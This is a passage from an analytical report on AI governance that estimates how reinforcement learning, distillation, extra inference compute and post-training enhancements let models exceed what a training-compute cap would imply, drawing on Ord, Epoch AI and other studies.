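Until reinforcement learning uses about as much compute as pre-training, it improves a model much more than the same compute would in pre-training. That advantage is gone by the time reinforcement learning uses ten times as much compute as pre-training. Ord wrote in November 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far from using equal compute for the two, and that perhaps one or two more jumps in capability remained available for relatively little compute.

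Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies to Ord, accepting that more inference is often the more efficient choice for tasks a model can already do but treating the 10,000-fold figure with caution. The slopes come from a handful of points on charts with few numbers, and better methods can change them. Khatri and colleagues' best method had more than twice the slope of GRPO, the method DeepSeek used, though their experiments used much less compute than o1 and o3. Epoch AI's earlier article on GPT-5 was more optimistic, estimating that tripling post-training compute helps at least as much as tripling pre-training compute. By Ord's rule, tripling reinforcement learning compute is worth only a factor of 1.4.

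If we keep Ord's conversion but double the slope, the exponent rises from 1/3 to 2/3. Scaling reinforcement learning from 1% to 100% of pre-training compute then gives a factor of 22 instead of 4.6, so a change of method matters about as much as a very large change in compute.

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 chip-hours on measuring such curves directly. For a fixed model and fixed training data, they describe the share of problems solved, R, after reinforcement-learning compute C as

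R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

where R₀ is the share at the start, A the ceiling, C_mid the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B the steepness. Suppose R₀ is 20%, A is 60% and B is 1 (invented numbers). At C_mid the model solves 40% of the problems, at ten times C_mid 56%, and at a hundred times 59.6%. No amount of further reinforcement learning brings it to 65%.

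The researchers fitted the formula to the first half of a run of 100,000 chip-hours on a model with 8 billion parameters, and it closely predicted the second half. The ceiling depends on the method as well as the model. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. A larger model also had a higher ceiling, so a cap that keeps models small would limit how much reinforcement learning can improve them, but only until someone improves the method or the training data.

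Developers' reports from 2026 describe steady gains with no sign of a ceiling yet. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that the model's success rate rose linearly with the logarithm of reinforcement-learning compute, and that accuracy rose smoothly on tasks outside the training data. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports a similarly long linear trend, and Cursor says that Composer 1.5 kept improving on its internal test as compute grew. These companies are describing their own products, and their results are also compatible with a ceiling, because the middle of an S-shaped curve looks straight on this scale.

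The results are much less predictable outside the training domain. Cheng and colleagues gave the same maths training to Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B. Both models improved at maths, but on many other tests one improved and the other got worse. A CEG estimated from maths scores is therefore weak evidence about a dangerous chemistry skill, unless the developer also trains on chemistry.

The gain from training also depends on the number of attempts. In most of the comparisons, and especially in maths, training raised the share of problems that the model solved on the first try but lowered the share it solved at least once in 1,024 tries. Qwen improved on both measures on a task called BoxNet, which it had rarely solved before training. Its success rose from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. Models also rarely succeed at a dangerous capability when it first emerges,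 so the BoxNet result may be the better guide, although it's only one task.

### A cap on pre-training or on total training

A cap that counts only pre-training leaves reinforcement learning unlimited, while a cap on total training makes developers divide their compute between the two. Suppose, following Ord's rule, that capability depends on P · R^(1/3), where P is pre-training compute and R is reinforcement-learning compute. Under a cap on P + R, the best split puts a quarter of the compute into reinforcement learning. Compared with the old split, in which reinforcement learning took 1%, the gain is equivalent to 2.2 times as much pre-training. With the steeper exponent of 2/3, the best share is 40% and the gain is a factor of 7.

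The next table gives the assessor's probability that the danger onset lies below a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP. It assumes that she drew her curve for models with 1% reinforcement learning, and that a developer under a pre-training cap would use ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training.

| What the developer does | Ord's rule (exponent 1/3) | Twice the slope (exponent 2/3) |
|---|---|---|
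| Keeps reinforcement learning at 1% | 25% | 25% |
| Finds the best split under a cap on the total | 33% | 46% |
| Adds reinforcement learning beyond a cap on pre-training | 50% | 75% |

The calculation ignores ceilings, so it probably overstates the gains from very large amounts of reinforcement learning. The developer in the last row uses about 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total, which few companies could afford. But a cap on pre-training compute alone is much less protective against any developer who can afford that much. A cap on total compute protects better, but developers can still weaken it by shifting compute from pre-training to uses that gain more per FLOP.

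A cap on the total is also harder to check. Reinforcement learning consists largely of generating text, so it may look much like serving customers to an outside inspector. An inspector who could see only how busy the chips were might miss much of the training.

### Inheriting ability from a teacher above the cap

Distillation can bypass both kinds of cap if a strong teacher already exists and, as under the European Commission's rules, its compute doesn't count toward the student's total. With very little compute of its own, a student can then reach a level that no developer could reach from scratch under the cap. The Decoder, an AI news site, reported from figures collected by Epoch AI that the reasoning training took under 10²⁰ FLOP for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning and about 10²³ for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra. One A100 chip at full speed could perform 10²⁰ FLOP in less than four days.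 Both models relied heavily on data written by other AI systems, so their totals leave out most of the compute behind their reasoning.

Models often inherit gains this way even when developers don't call it distillation. Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek-V3, the starting point for the reasoning model R1, had learned partly from an earlier version of R1. The ordinary version of Grok-3 does so well on competition maths that Epoch AI suspects xAI trained it on the output of reasoning models. Comparing R1 with V3 would underestimate the gain from reasoning training, because V3 already has some of that gain.

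How much a student model learns from its teacher depends on the task and on how similar the two models are. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma and Qwen3-14B on 40,000 maths solutions written by Qwen3-32B, a larger model from Alibaba. Gemma got worse on every test outside maths. Qwen3-14B, from the same family as the teacher, also forgot a good deal, but it improved on some tests of knowledge and planning and beat the versions trained by reinforcement learning on GPQA Diamond. Cheng and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning strengthens every method that leads to a right answer, while imitation strengthens only the methods the teacher showed.

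Benchmarks may also make students seem closer to their teachers in ability than they are. Epoch AI observes that distilled models do disproportionately well on benchmarks and tend to be more brittle in other uses. That brittleness may not matter to someone who wants help with one well-defined dangerous task, since the student needs to be good only at that task, and the teacher can write thousands of training examples for it if the teacher's safeguards allow.

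Imitation alone seldom takes a student past its teacher, so a cap on training compute still has some effect on distillation if it comes into force before anyone has trained a dangerous teacher. Students would then catch up with the strongest models that existed at that time. A developer could train a student further with reinforcement learning, and it would start from a better position than an ordinary model of its size because it would get more of its first attempts right. The assessor should therefore include in her starting material the strongest model whose answers people can obtain and any public collections of such answers.

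Epoch AI thinks that a model below some number of parameters is probably too small to be a strong general agent, however a developer distils it. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is enough to train a model with 70 billion parameters on 2.4 trillion tokens, and nobody has shown whether such a model is above or below that minimum size.

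## Estimating how far inference compute can replace training compute

A cap on training compute doesn't limit inference compute, so someone who needs one very good answer may get it from a small model by running it for much longer. To account for this, an analyst has to estimate how much extra inference compute makes up for a tenfold cut in training compute, and how much training compute can be replaced before more inference stops helping.

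### Ways to spend more inference compute

A user can let a model reason for longer, have it answer many times (repeated sampling) and pick one using a vote, a verifier or an automatic test, or have software search through possible next steps. Longer reasoning takes more time as well as more compute, because each token depends on the ones before it. Repeated attempts don't depend on each other, so a thousand chips can run a thousand of them at once. Game-playing systems use Monte Carlo tree search, which calls the model many times to look ahead before each move.

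An agent can also work for longer, with more rounds of running code, reading the results and trying again. This comes closest to the assessor's month-long research project, but most published measurements cover the other three methods.

### The iso-capability curve

An iso-capability curve joins all the combinations of training and inference compute that give the same performance. The table shows points on a hypothetical curve for a 60% score on a test.

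| Training compute (FLOP) | Inference compute needed per task (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 9 × 10¹³ |
| 10²⁶ | 10¹⁴ |
| 10²⁵ | 3 × 10¹⁵ |
| 10²⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| 10²³ | No amount is enough |

These points form a rough L on a graph with training compute on the horizontal axis and inference compute on the vertical axis, and inference can replace training only around the bend. The curve is nearly flat on the right because even an excellent model needs some inference compute to write out an answer. It is nearly vertical on the left because more inference won't supply necessary knowledge that a model lacks.

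The exchange rate is the number of OOMs of inference compute needed to save one OOM of training compute at the same performance. In the table, it is about 1.5 between 10²⁶ and 10²⁵, and about 2.5 between 10²⁵ and 10²⁴. If a score rises by b_T points for each OOM of training compute and by b_I points for each OOM of inference compute, the exchange rate is

r = b_T / b_I

With 10 points for training and 7 for inference, the rate is about 1.4. The span is the total training compute that inference can replace before the curve turns vertical. In the table, it is between 2 and 3 OOMs starting from 10²⁶.

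For someone who needs only a few answers, the span of the trade-off matters more than its exchange rate. An attempt using ten thousand times the assessor's 10¹⁸ FLOP would take about a year on one A100, or nine hours on a thousand of them. A determined organisation could pay for that even at a poor exchange rate, but past the end of the span, spending more on inference would not replace any more training compute.

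### Early measurements on school maths and programming contests

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) introduced GSM8K, the school maths test later used to compare PaLM and Minerva. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 models on it and used a verifier to choose among 100 solutions to each test problem. This helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger, so a 6-billion-parameter model could roughly match a 175-billion-parameter model that answered once.

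The exchange rate depends on whether the small model's inference compute is compared with what it needs for a single answer or with what the large model needs. Davidson and colleagues put the inference compute at 200 times the small model's usual amount (2.3 OOMs), since the verifier has to read each of the 100 solutions. If both sizes trained on the same amount of text, this replaced about 1.5 OOMs of training compute, a rate of 1.6 OOMs of inference per OOM of training. But an iso-capability curve compares the small model with the large one, which uses 29 times as much compute per token. The small model used only about 7 times as much inference compute as the large one (0.8 OOMs), which gives a rate of about 0.6. It isn't always clear which comparison a published rate uses. An analyst who wants to know what someone could get out of a particular small model needs the rate based on that model's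 single-answer compute.

Cobbe and colleagues also estimated, by straight-line extrapolation, that a model would need 10¹⁶ parameters, about 57,000 times as many as the largest GPT-3, to reach 80% on GSM8K by fine-tuning alone. Two years later, *TinyGSM* (2023) reported 81.5% with a verifier and a model of only 1.3 billion parameters. Most of the gain came from fine-tuning on problems and solutions written by GPT-3.5, which raised the score from 44.6% to 68.2%. The verifier, which uses extra inference compute, added the other 13 points.

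AlphaCode, a DeepMind system for programming contests, took repeated sampling much further by writing a very large number of programs for each problem, filtering them, and submitting up to ten. According to *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), the share of problems it solved rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of samples and with the logarithm of training compute. Larger models gained more from each tenfold increase in samples.

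Inference therefore becomes a worse substitute for training compute as the target score rises. As an invented example, suppose a small model gains 10 points for every OOM of samples and a larger one gains 12, both starting from zero. To solve 30% of the problems, the small model needs 3 OOMs of samples and the larger one 2.5. To solve 60%, they need 6 and 5. The same saving in training compute therefore takes half an OOM of extra samples at the lower target and a full OOM at the higher one.

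### Villalobos and Atkinson's exchange rates

The best-known general estimates come from Epoch AI. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, looked at five techniques. Two of them use extra training compute to make a model cheaper to run, which doesn't help anyone stay under a cap. They couldn't fit a curve for chain-of-thought prompting, because a user either applies it or doesn't. The other two gave these results:

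| Technique | Tested on | Most training compute saved | Inference compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | Hex, a board game | 1.6 OOMs | 1.6 OOMs |
| Repeated sampling, 10 submissions | Programming contests | 1 OOM | 1.45 OOMs |
| Repeated sampling, unlimited submissions | Programming contests | 3 OOMs | 6 OOMs |

In Hex, the amount of search needed to replace training compute depended on the level of play. Weak players needed 1.6 orders of magnitude (OOMs) more search to save one OOM of training compute, while strong players needed 1.1 OOMs more search to save 1.6 OOMs. There was no such trade-off at perfect play, because no amount of training in the data reached that level without search.

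From these cases, Villalobos and Atkinson estimated what someone could do with a model like GPT-4:

| Kind of task | Training compute saved | Inference compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | About 1 OOM | 1 to 2 OOMs |
| Step-by-step reasoning, or tasks that split into easier parts | About 2 OOMs | 2 to 3 OOMs |
| Tasks where a program can check answers and failures cost little | 3 to 4 OOMs | 5 to 6 OOMs |

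The figure in the first row excludes tasks that need specific facts or very particular skills. It is the most quoted and probably the least directly measured, since it generalises from a board game, programming contests and maths problems to most uses of language. The last row extrapolates the AlphaCode curve over twice the range of the data. Villalobos and Atkinson have low confidence in the large span. On Minerva's maths problems, the gains levelled off even when any correct sample counted as a success.

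The third row matters most for dangerous capabilities because a few of them may fit it. Villalobos and Atkinson suggest hacking as a possible example. An attacker with a copy of the target software can make thousands of attempts and see immediately whether each one works. Someone designing a pathogen has to run a slow and expensive laboratory experiment to check each idea, so the ten-submission row is a better guide to pathogen design. The two rows differ by 2 OOMs of training compute.

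### Why more attempts stop helping

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model with a success rate of 0.1% has a 63% chance of solving the problem in 1,000 attempts. A larger model with a success rate of 1% has the same chance in 100 attempts. So if ten times as much training compute makes success on each attempt ten times as likely, ten times as many attempts can replace that increase in training compute.

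Repeated sampling helps only with problems the model has some chance of solving. Suppose it solves half of the problems 2% of the time and the other half never. Its average success rate is 1%, and applying that rate to every problem would give an estimate of 63% solved with 100 attempts each. The model would actually solve about 43%, and no number of attempts would get it past 50%. More training can make some of the impossible problems solvable, which more sampling can't do.

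*Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (Levi, 2026) analyses how training changes the benefit of extra attempts, using a simple statistical model that learns from examples of varying difficulty. The failure rate after k attempts falls in proportion to k^(−β). With β at 0.25, a hundredfold increase in attempts cuts failures by a factor of about 3, and with β at 0.5 it cuts them tenfold. Training raises β until it reaches a limit set by how many cases are inherently hard. Levi therefore recommends using compute for training until β is close to the limit, and for more attempts after that. A model kept far below the limit by a cap on training compute would gain less from each extra attempt. But Levi's model is a form of linear regression, and he tested it only on simulations, image labels and a small maths experiment. His results are a reason to expect this pattern in large language models, but they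 aren't evidence that those models follow it.

Mistakes in choosing an answer also limit how much extra sampling helps. In Cobbe and colleagues' experiments, scores rose up to about 400 solutions per problem and then fell, probably because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that fools the verifier. Halder and Pehlevan (2026), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, found the same effect in a mathematical model and in tests on two small language models, with another model rating the answers. More samples keep helping if the judge is good enough, but with a poor judge, results get worse beyond a certain number. In their mathematical model, the advantage of inference over training also shrinks as tasks get harder.

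### A test on current models

Most of these estimates predate reasoning models, which developers train to make good use of long answers. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) checks the exchange rate between training and inference compute on newer models. Ruiloba Portilla did the work during a fellowship at MIRI, whose researchers proposed the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. He took test results and token counts from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, and training compute figures from Epoch AI's database.

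His four main tests were GPQA Diamond, the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, Humanity's Last Exam (a set of very hard expert questions), and a test of reasoning over long documents. For each test, he sorted the results into eight bands by the number of tokens the model wrote and averaged the ten best scores in each band. He then repeated this for models grouped by training compute, and again for models grouped by release date.

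For models from every period, scores rose with the number of tokens and then levelled off or fell. Models with more training compute scored higher at every token budget. Newer models scored higher for the same number of tokens and could usually use more tokens before levelling off, but the rate of gain showed no consistent trend. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that saving one order of magnitude (OOM) of training compute takes about 1.4 OOMs of inference compute, and that caps on training compute therefore remain useful.

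His token counts don't support the figure of 1.4, which comes from a single score, 70% on GPQA Diamond. Models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to reach that score, and models trained with about 10²⁵ needed 111,300. The first group needed 14 times as many tokens, or 1.16 OOMs more. At a rate of 1.4, it would have needed 2.8 million.

Even 1.16 is very uncertain. Each group of models covers half an OOM of training compute, so a model in one group may have used 0.5 to 1.5 OOMs more than a model in the other. From that alone, the rate could be anywhere from about 0.8 to 2.3.

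Tokens are also an imperfect measure of compute, as Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges, because larger models use more FLOP per token. Villalobos and Atkinson's rule of thumb is that the FLOP per token is about the square root of the training FLOP. If that held here, the smaller models would use about 3.2 times less compute per token, so 14 times the tokens would take only 4.5 times the inference compute, or 0.66 OOMs more.

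The rate may also look too low because the smaller models may have had much more reasoning training than the larger ones. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so if the totals cover each question once, the larger models used about 560 tokens per question and the smaller ones about 8,100. An ordinary chat answer is about 560 tokens long, while 8,100 is typical of a reasoning model. If the models' training did differ in this way, some of the saving came from reinforcement learning, and the rate for inference alone would be higher.

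The levelling-off could also have several causes. Scores may be nearing the test's maximum, though this is less likely on Humanity's Last Exam because it is so hard. Another possible cause is that each point on these curves averages different models, and the ones that write the most tokens are not necessarily the best. A fall at the right-hand end may only mean that some mediocre models write long answers. A real plateau would appear in a single model as its token budget increased.

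The closest thing to that in Ruiloba Portilla's data is a comparison of gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two open models that OpenAI released on the same day. The larger one took 9 times as much training compute but uses only 1.4 times as many parameters for each token, so their token counts are nearly comparable. He compared their scores at different reasoning-effort settings, and the larger model did better on every test. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it also gained 5 times as many points for each tenfold increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests agents on customer-service tasks, the smaller model gained more. In general, the larger model benefited more from extra tokens on harder tests.

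Ruiloba Portilla's comparison suggests that inference replaces training compute less effectively on harder, longer tasks, although he writes at one point that it does so most effectively on them. If the larger model gains more from extra tokens on hard tasks, then the smaller one falls further behind as both use more, and extra inference can't close the gap. This agrees with AlphaCode and with Halder and Pehlevan's model. But each slope in the gpt-oss comparison is based on only two points, so one unusual score could change it a lot.

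His data also leave out two of the most important cases for a danger distribution. The first is repeated sampling and filtering, which he names as a subject for further study, since his data cover only single runs. The second is hacking, where a program can often check the result and Villalobos and Atkinson's longest span might apply. A plateau on science questions is weak evidence of how well an agent given ten or a hundred times more tokens would do at breaking into a computer network.

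### Models built to be sampled many times

So far the small model has been one that a developer designed for ordinary use. A developer who expects users to sample many times can design the model differently. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, combine training and sampling in one formula, which they call a Train-to-Test scaling law. In its simpler version, the loss on a task after k samples is

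L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to data. The developer has a training budget of 6·N·D FLOP and an inference budget of 2·N·k FLOP for each token of the answer. A smaller N leaves room for more training tokens and also for more samples.

The usual rule for spending a training budget is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, which minimises the loss of a model that answers once. Roberts and colleagues find that a developer who plans to draw many samples from the model should train a much smaller one on far more text. They fitted their scaling law to 106 models with between 5 million and 901 million parameters.

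They then compared models trained with 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOP each and given the same small inference budget. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best of the heavily trained small models had 37 million parameters and succeeded 49.9% of the time. The best model that followed the usual rule had 455 million parameters and succeeded 27.3% of the time. By the formulas above, the small model had seen about 3,100 tokens per parameter and could make 27 attempts, while the larger one had seen 21 tokens per parameter and could make 2. Small, heavily trained models did better on all eight tasks and kept some of the advantage after fine-tuning.

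A developer under a training compute cap can train a smaller model on more data without using more training compute. With 10²⁴ FLOP, the usual rule gives a model of about 90 billion parameters trained on 1.8 trillion tokens. The developer could instead train 10 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens, and the user could make nine times as many attempts for the same inference compute. An analyst who assumes that developers always follow the usual rule will underestimate what a capped model can do with a large inference budget.

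It is unclear how much this matters near 10²⁴ FLOP, because all the models had under a billion parameters and the tasks were simple. Even the better models rarely succeeded on several of the tasks. On a set of easy science questions, for example, the success rates were 0.14% and 0.07%. The measure also counts a task as solved if any attempt is right, which assumes a perfect way to identify the right attempt. Finally, the formula implies that there is less reason to use a smaller model as the inference budget grows, because G/k^γ approaches zero for a model of any size. Someone with an almost unlimited budget for one task would be better off with a larger model.

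Very small models may also never learn the rare, difficult skills that a dangerous task requires. Ruiloba Portilla cites Huang and colleagues, who found that a model below a critical size fails to learn such skills from any amount of data, because common tasks use up its capacity. Even so, he estimates that developers' models are shrinking by about 40% a year relative to the size that the usual rule recommends.

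### Ord's argument about running models

Toby Ord has made the strongest case that inference scaling undermines limits on training compute. He first published it with Forethought in February 2025 as *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, then revised it as a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI that October. He makes two arguments, one about running finished models and one about using inference to train new ones.

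For finished models, he offers a rule of thumb:

effective OOMs = OOMs of pre-training + 0.7 × OOMs of inference

A factor of 0.7 means that about 1.4 OOMs of inference compute can replace one OOM of training compute. With 10,000 times the usual inference compute, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP gains 2.8 OOMs of effective training compute and performs like one trained with almost 10²⁷ FLOP. Ord expects people to do this at first for a small number of important tasks, where even 100,000 times the usual inference compute might be worth it.

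The rate is within the range that Villalobos and Atkinson estimated, but their estimates cover shorter spans than Ord's example needs. They expected inference to replace 3 OOMs of training compute only where a program can check the answers with little compute. Ord recognises that current methods often reach plateaus, but replies that developers keep finding ways past them. His example is OpenAI's o3, which used 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini on the ARC-AGI puzzles. However, these are different models with different training, and most of the rise in scores on the chart he reproduces comes from changing the model. On that chart, o1-mini and o1-preview score between 8% and 13%, the o1 models between 25% and 32%, and the o3 models between 76% and 88%. The chart therefore doesn't show one model benefiting from 10,000 times more compute.

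The assessor's result depends much more on the span, meaning the limit on how much training compute inference can replace, than on the small differences between published rates. The table gives her probability that AI becomes dangerous below a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute if people use more inference compute than the 10¹⁸ FLOP per attempt she assumed. It uses Ord's factor of 0.7 and three different spans.

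| Extra inference compute | No limit | Limit of 2 OOMs | Limit of 1 OOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 10 times | 19% | 19% | 19% |
| 100 times | 34% | 34% | 25% |
| 10,000 times | 70% | 50% | 25% |

These figures are too high if her 10¹⁸ FLOP already uses up part of the span. By the square-root rule, that much compute lets a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP write about a million tokens. This is far more than a science question needs, but it may be little for a month of research.

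In the October report, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) expects inference scaling to "complicate" training-compute thresholds, a milder claim than the February essay's warning that it could "derail" governance by such thresholds. Ord adds that regulators need not abandon thresholds, because models trained with a lot of compute also benefit from extra inference, and the most capable models will probably still be among them.

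This is a good defence of a threshold that only has to pick out the strongest models for closer inspection, but a weaker defence of a cap, which has to keep every permitted model below a fixed level of danger. A model above that level could help someone plan an attack even if a larger model would help more. Ruiloba Portilla's finding that more training compute gives higher scores at every token budget has the same limitation.

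The amount of inference compute that is practical to use depends on the kind of danger. If a model needs 100 times more inference compute to reach some ability, the same chips can run only 1% as many copies of it. Ord expects this to soften the impact of the first human-level systems, which may at first cost more than human workers. The higher compute requirement would also slow a company trying to automate its research with thousands of copies, but it does little to stop someone who needs only a few answers. The October report points out that, with more inference compute, more models could give useful help with chemical or biological weapons. The assessor should therefore allow a larger inference budget per task when a handful of successes would be enough to cause harm.

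The price of inference is also falling quickly. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on Artificial Analysis's combined index falls 73-fold a year at the median. His other averages are 27-fold without the earliest score level and 32,000-fold with it, so such estimates are unstable. At the median rate, in a little over two years 10,000 times the inference compute would cost what the original amount costs now. But part of the fall comes from better-trained and smaller models that need less compute for the same score, and an analyst may already have counted those gains. A lower price also doesn't extend the span, though it lets more people reach the end of it.

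### Ord's argument about training on inference

Ord's other argument concerns iterated distillation and amplification. A developer gives a model a lot of inference compute so that it performs better than usual, trains a new model to produce the same results without the extra compute, and then repeats the process with the new model. Each round makes the gain from inference permanent.

AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing system, improved in this way. Its first version chose moves at random, and tree search made it somewhat better. After every 25,000 games the model played against itself, DeepMind trained it to predict the moves that search had chosen and who had won. Within 36 hours it overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, and it levelled off after 40 days and 29 million games. Its final rating was 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, compared with just over 3,000 for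 the best human players. So even after more than a thousand rounds of training, the model had not learned everything that search added.

Go suits this method unusually well because its rules determine who has won, whereas most language model tasks have no rules that settle whether the model succeeded. Ord says it is not at all clear that the method would work for language models, since it might level off quickly or need ever larger models. In October he added that the absence of any known success should give readers pause. He also mentions that xAI used about 10²⁶ FLOP of post-training on Grok 4 without much apparent improvement, though he treats this as inconclusive.

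Parts of the loop are already common. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems also trains a model towards its own successful attempts, and DeepSeek-V3 learned from an early version of R1, which was close to one full round of the loop. Ruiloba Portilla finds this argument harder to dismiss than the one about finished models. His evidence is that developers train smaller models on more text and that inference is getting much cheaper, both of which make it easier to generate training data. As he says, these are only preconditions, and companies that want to serve customers cheaply would make the same choices.

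Under a cap, the effect of such a loop depends on whether the compute for generating data counts. If it doesn't, a developer can use unlimited inference to produce better training data. If it does, each round uses up part of the allowance, but even a strict limit allows a lot of data generation. Within the 10²³ FLOP that the MIRI researchers' treaty allows for post-training, a model that uses 10¹¹ parameters for each token could make 100 attempts, each 10,000 tokens long, at half a million different problems, about ten times as many problems as Cheng and colleagues used in their maths training. The developer would still need some compute to train on the results and a reliable way to tell which attempts succeeded.

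## Combining the gains into one shift of the distribution

The assessor now has separate estimates of the gains from prompting, scaffolding, reinforcement learning and extra inference compute. She needs to combine them into a single shift to correct her curve. Multiplying them usually overstates the shift, because some of the gains partly overlap.

### Adding gains on a log scale

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* treats a better method as a factor that moves the whole curve of capability against training compute to the left. An enhancement with a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of G has the same effect, because a developer who uses it needs only 1/G of the training compute to reach the same capability. On a logarithmic axis, dividing by G means subtracting log₁₀ G, so a gain of 10 moves the danger distribution down by 1 order of magnitude (OOM), and a gain of 3 moves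 it down by 0.48 OOM. The distribution keeps its shape if G is the same for models of every size.

For two enhancements A and B used together,

log₁₀ G_AB = log₁₀ G_A + log₁₀ G_B + I

where I is the interaction between them. If B helps by the same factor whether or not the model already has A, the gains are independent, I is zero and the two shifts add. I is negative if the enhancements overlap, and positive if each makes the other more useful. Most papers test one enhancement at a time, so they give G_A and G_B but not I. Davidson and colleagues suspected that combined gains fall well below the product of the separate ones, but they had too little data to check.

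An analyst can avoid guessing I by measuring each gain on top of the enhancements already counted. Davidson and colleagues found one such case in AlphaCode. With all of AlphaCode's other enhancements in place, a 300-million-parameter model that wrote a million programs per problem beat a 9-billion-parameter model that wrote 1,000. The larger model took about 100 times as much compute to train, so writing 1,000 times as many programs was worth more than a 100-fold increase in training compute.

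### Where the gains overlap

The gains from chain-of-thought prompting and reasoning training overlap. In *Prompting Science Report 2*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested chain-of-thought prompts on ordinary models and reasoning models. Ordinary models improved modestly on average, though their answers varied more. Reasoning models gained very little and took 20% to 80% longer. Multiplying the 2023 figure of 9 for chain of thought by a factor of 10 for reasoning training therefore overstates a reasoning model's combined gain by almost an order of magnitude.

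Post-training also replaces some of the gain from scaffolds, as the MLE-bench results suggested. METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete, similarly found in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) that the coding scaffolds Anthropic and OpenAI built for their own models did no better than METR's default scaffolds, one of which simply has the agent act, look at the result and repeat. The comparison covered only two models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, but it is still a reason not to assume a large gain from a better scaffold for a recent model that already has a basic one.

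The gain from reasoning training already includes the effect of some extra inference compute, which Epoch AI estimated accounts for about half of its factor of 10. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord used the same data on Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet and attributed a larger share to inference. He drew a line through the reasoning model's scores at different answer lengths and measured how far below it the older model scored at its own answer length.

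| Test | Points from training, at equal length | Points from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Ord admits that a straight line probably exaggerates the share on the mock AIME, where scores are close to the limits of the scale. The division is also somewhat artificial, because the training teaches the model to use reasoning up to 30 times as long. A model without that training would not get the 28 points on MATH just by writing more. An analyst should count the combined 34 points only once, however she divides them.

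Longer tasks complicate this further, because they take more compute even when nobody is spending extra to improve performance. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* proposes counting a gain as inference scaling only when it comes from spending more relative to what a human would cost for the same task. By that standard, an assessor would include the tokens any competent agent needs for a month of research in the basic inference budget, and count only the tokens allowed beyond that as an enhancement.

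The gains from different ways of using inference compute also overlap. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) compared reasoning models with and without their long thinking stage. As the number of attempts grew, the models without it matched or beat the others at getting at least one answer right, and used far fewer tokens. So the assessor shouldn't multiply a figure for longer reasoning by one for repeated attempts without checking what the two achieve together on the same budget.

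### A combined estimate from 2024

The most detailed attempt to combine many enhancements is *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, which Lifland, Becker and Campos published in March 2024 as part of the risk-assessment work of SaferAI, an organisation that studies the risks of AI models. They wanted to know how much more capable a model would become after its developer released the parameters or somebody stole them.

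They collected 19 techniques from 2020 to 2023, many of them from Davidson and colleagues' review, and adjusted each technique's CEG to reflect an imagined average task. For example, they gave WebGPT a CEG of 20 for question answering but 8 overall, because they judged that it helps with about two of the five kinds of task they considered important.

Then they combined the techniques within five categories. When a new technique joined a category, they took its gain and the category's existing total, raised the smaller to a power between 0 and 1, and multiplied the two. They called that power composability. The earlier scaffolds had a total gain of 7. LATS, the tree-search scaffold, had a gain of 20 and overlapped heavily with them, so they used a power of 0.4. The new total was 20 × 7^0.4, or about 44, instead of the 140 that multiplying the gains directly would give.

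To combine the categories, they sorted the totals from largest to smallest and applied

G = C₀ · C₁^M · C₂^(M²) · C₃^(M³) · C₄^(M⁴)

with M = 0.6. The largest total counts in full and each smaller one counts less. Applied to their final totals, the formula gives:

| Category | Total gain | Power | OOMs added | OOMs if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data for fine-tuning | 169 | 1 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
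| Choosing among solutions | 161 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Prompting | 45 | 0.36 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| Scaffolding | 44 | 0.22 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Tools | 16 | 0.13 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| All five | | | 4.7 | 8.9 |

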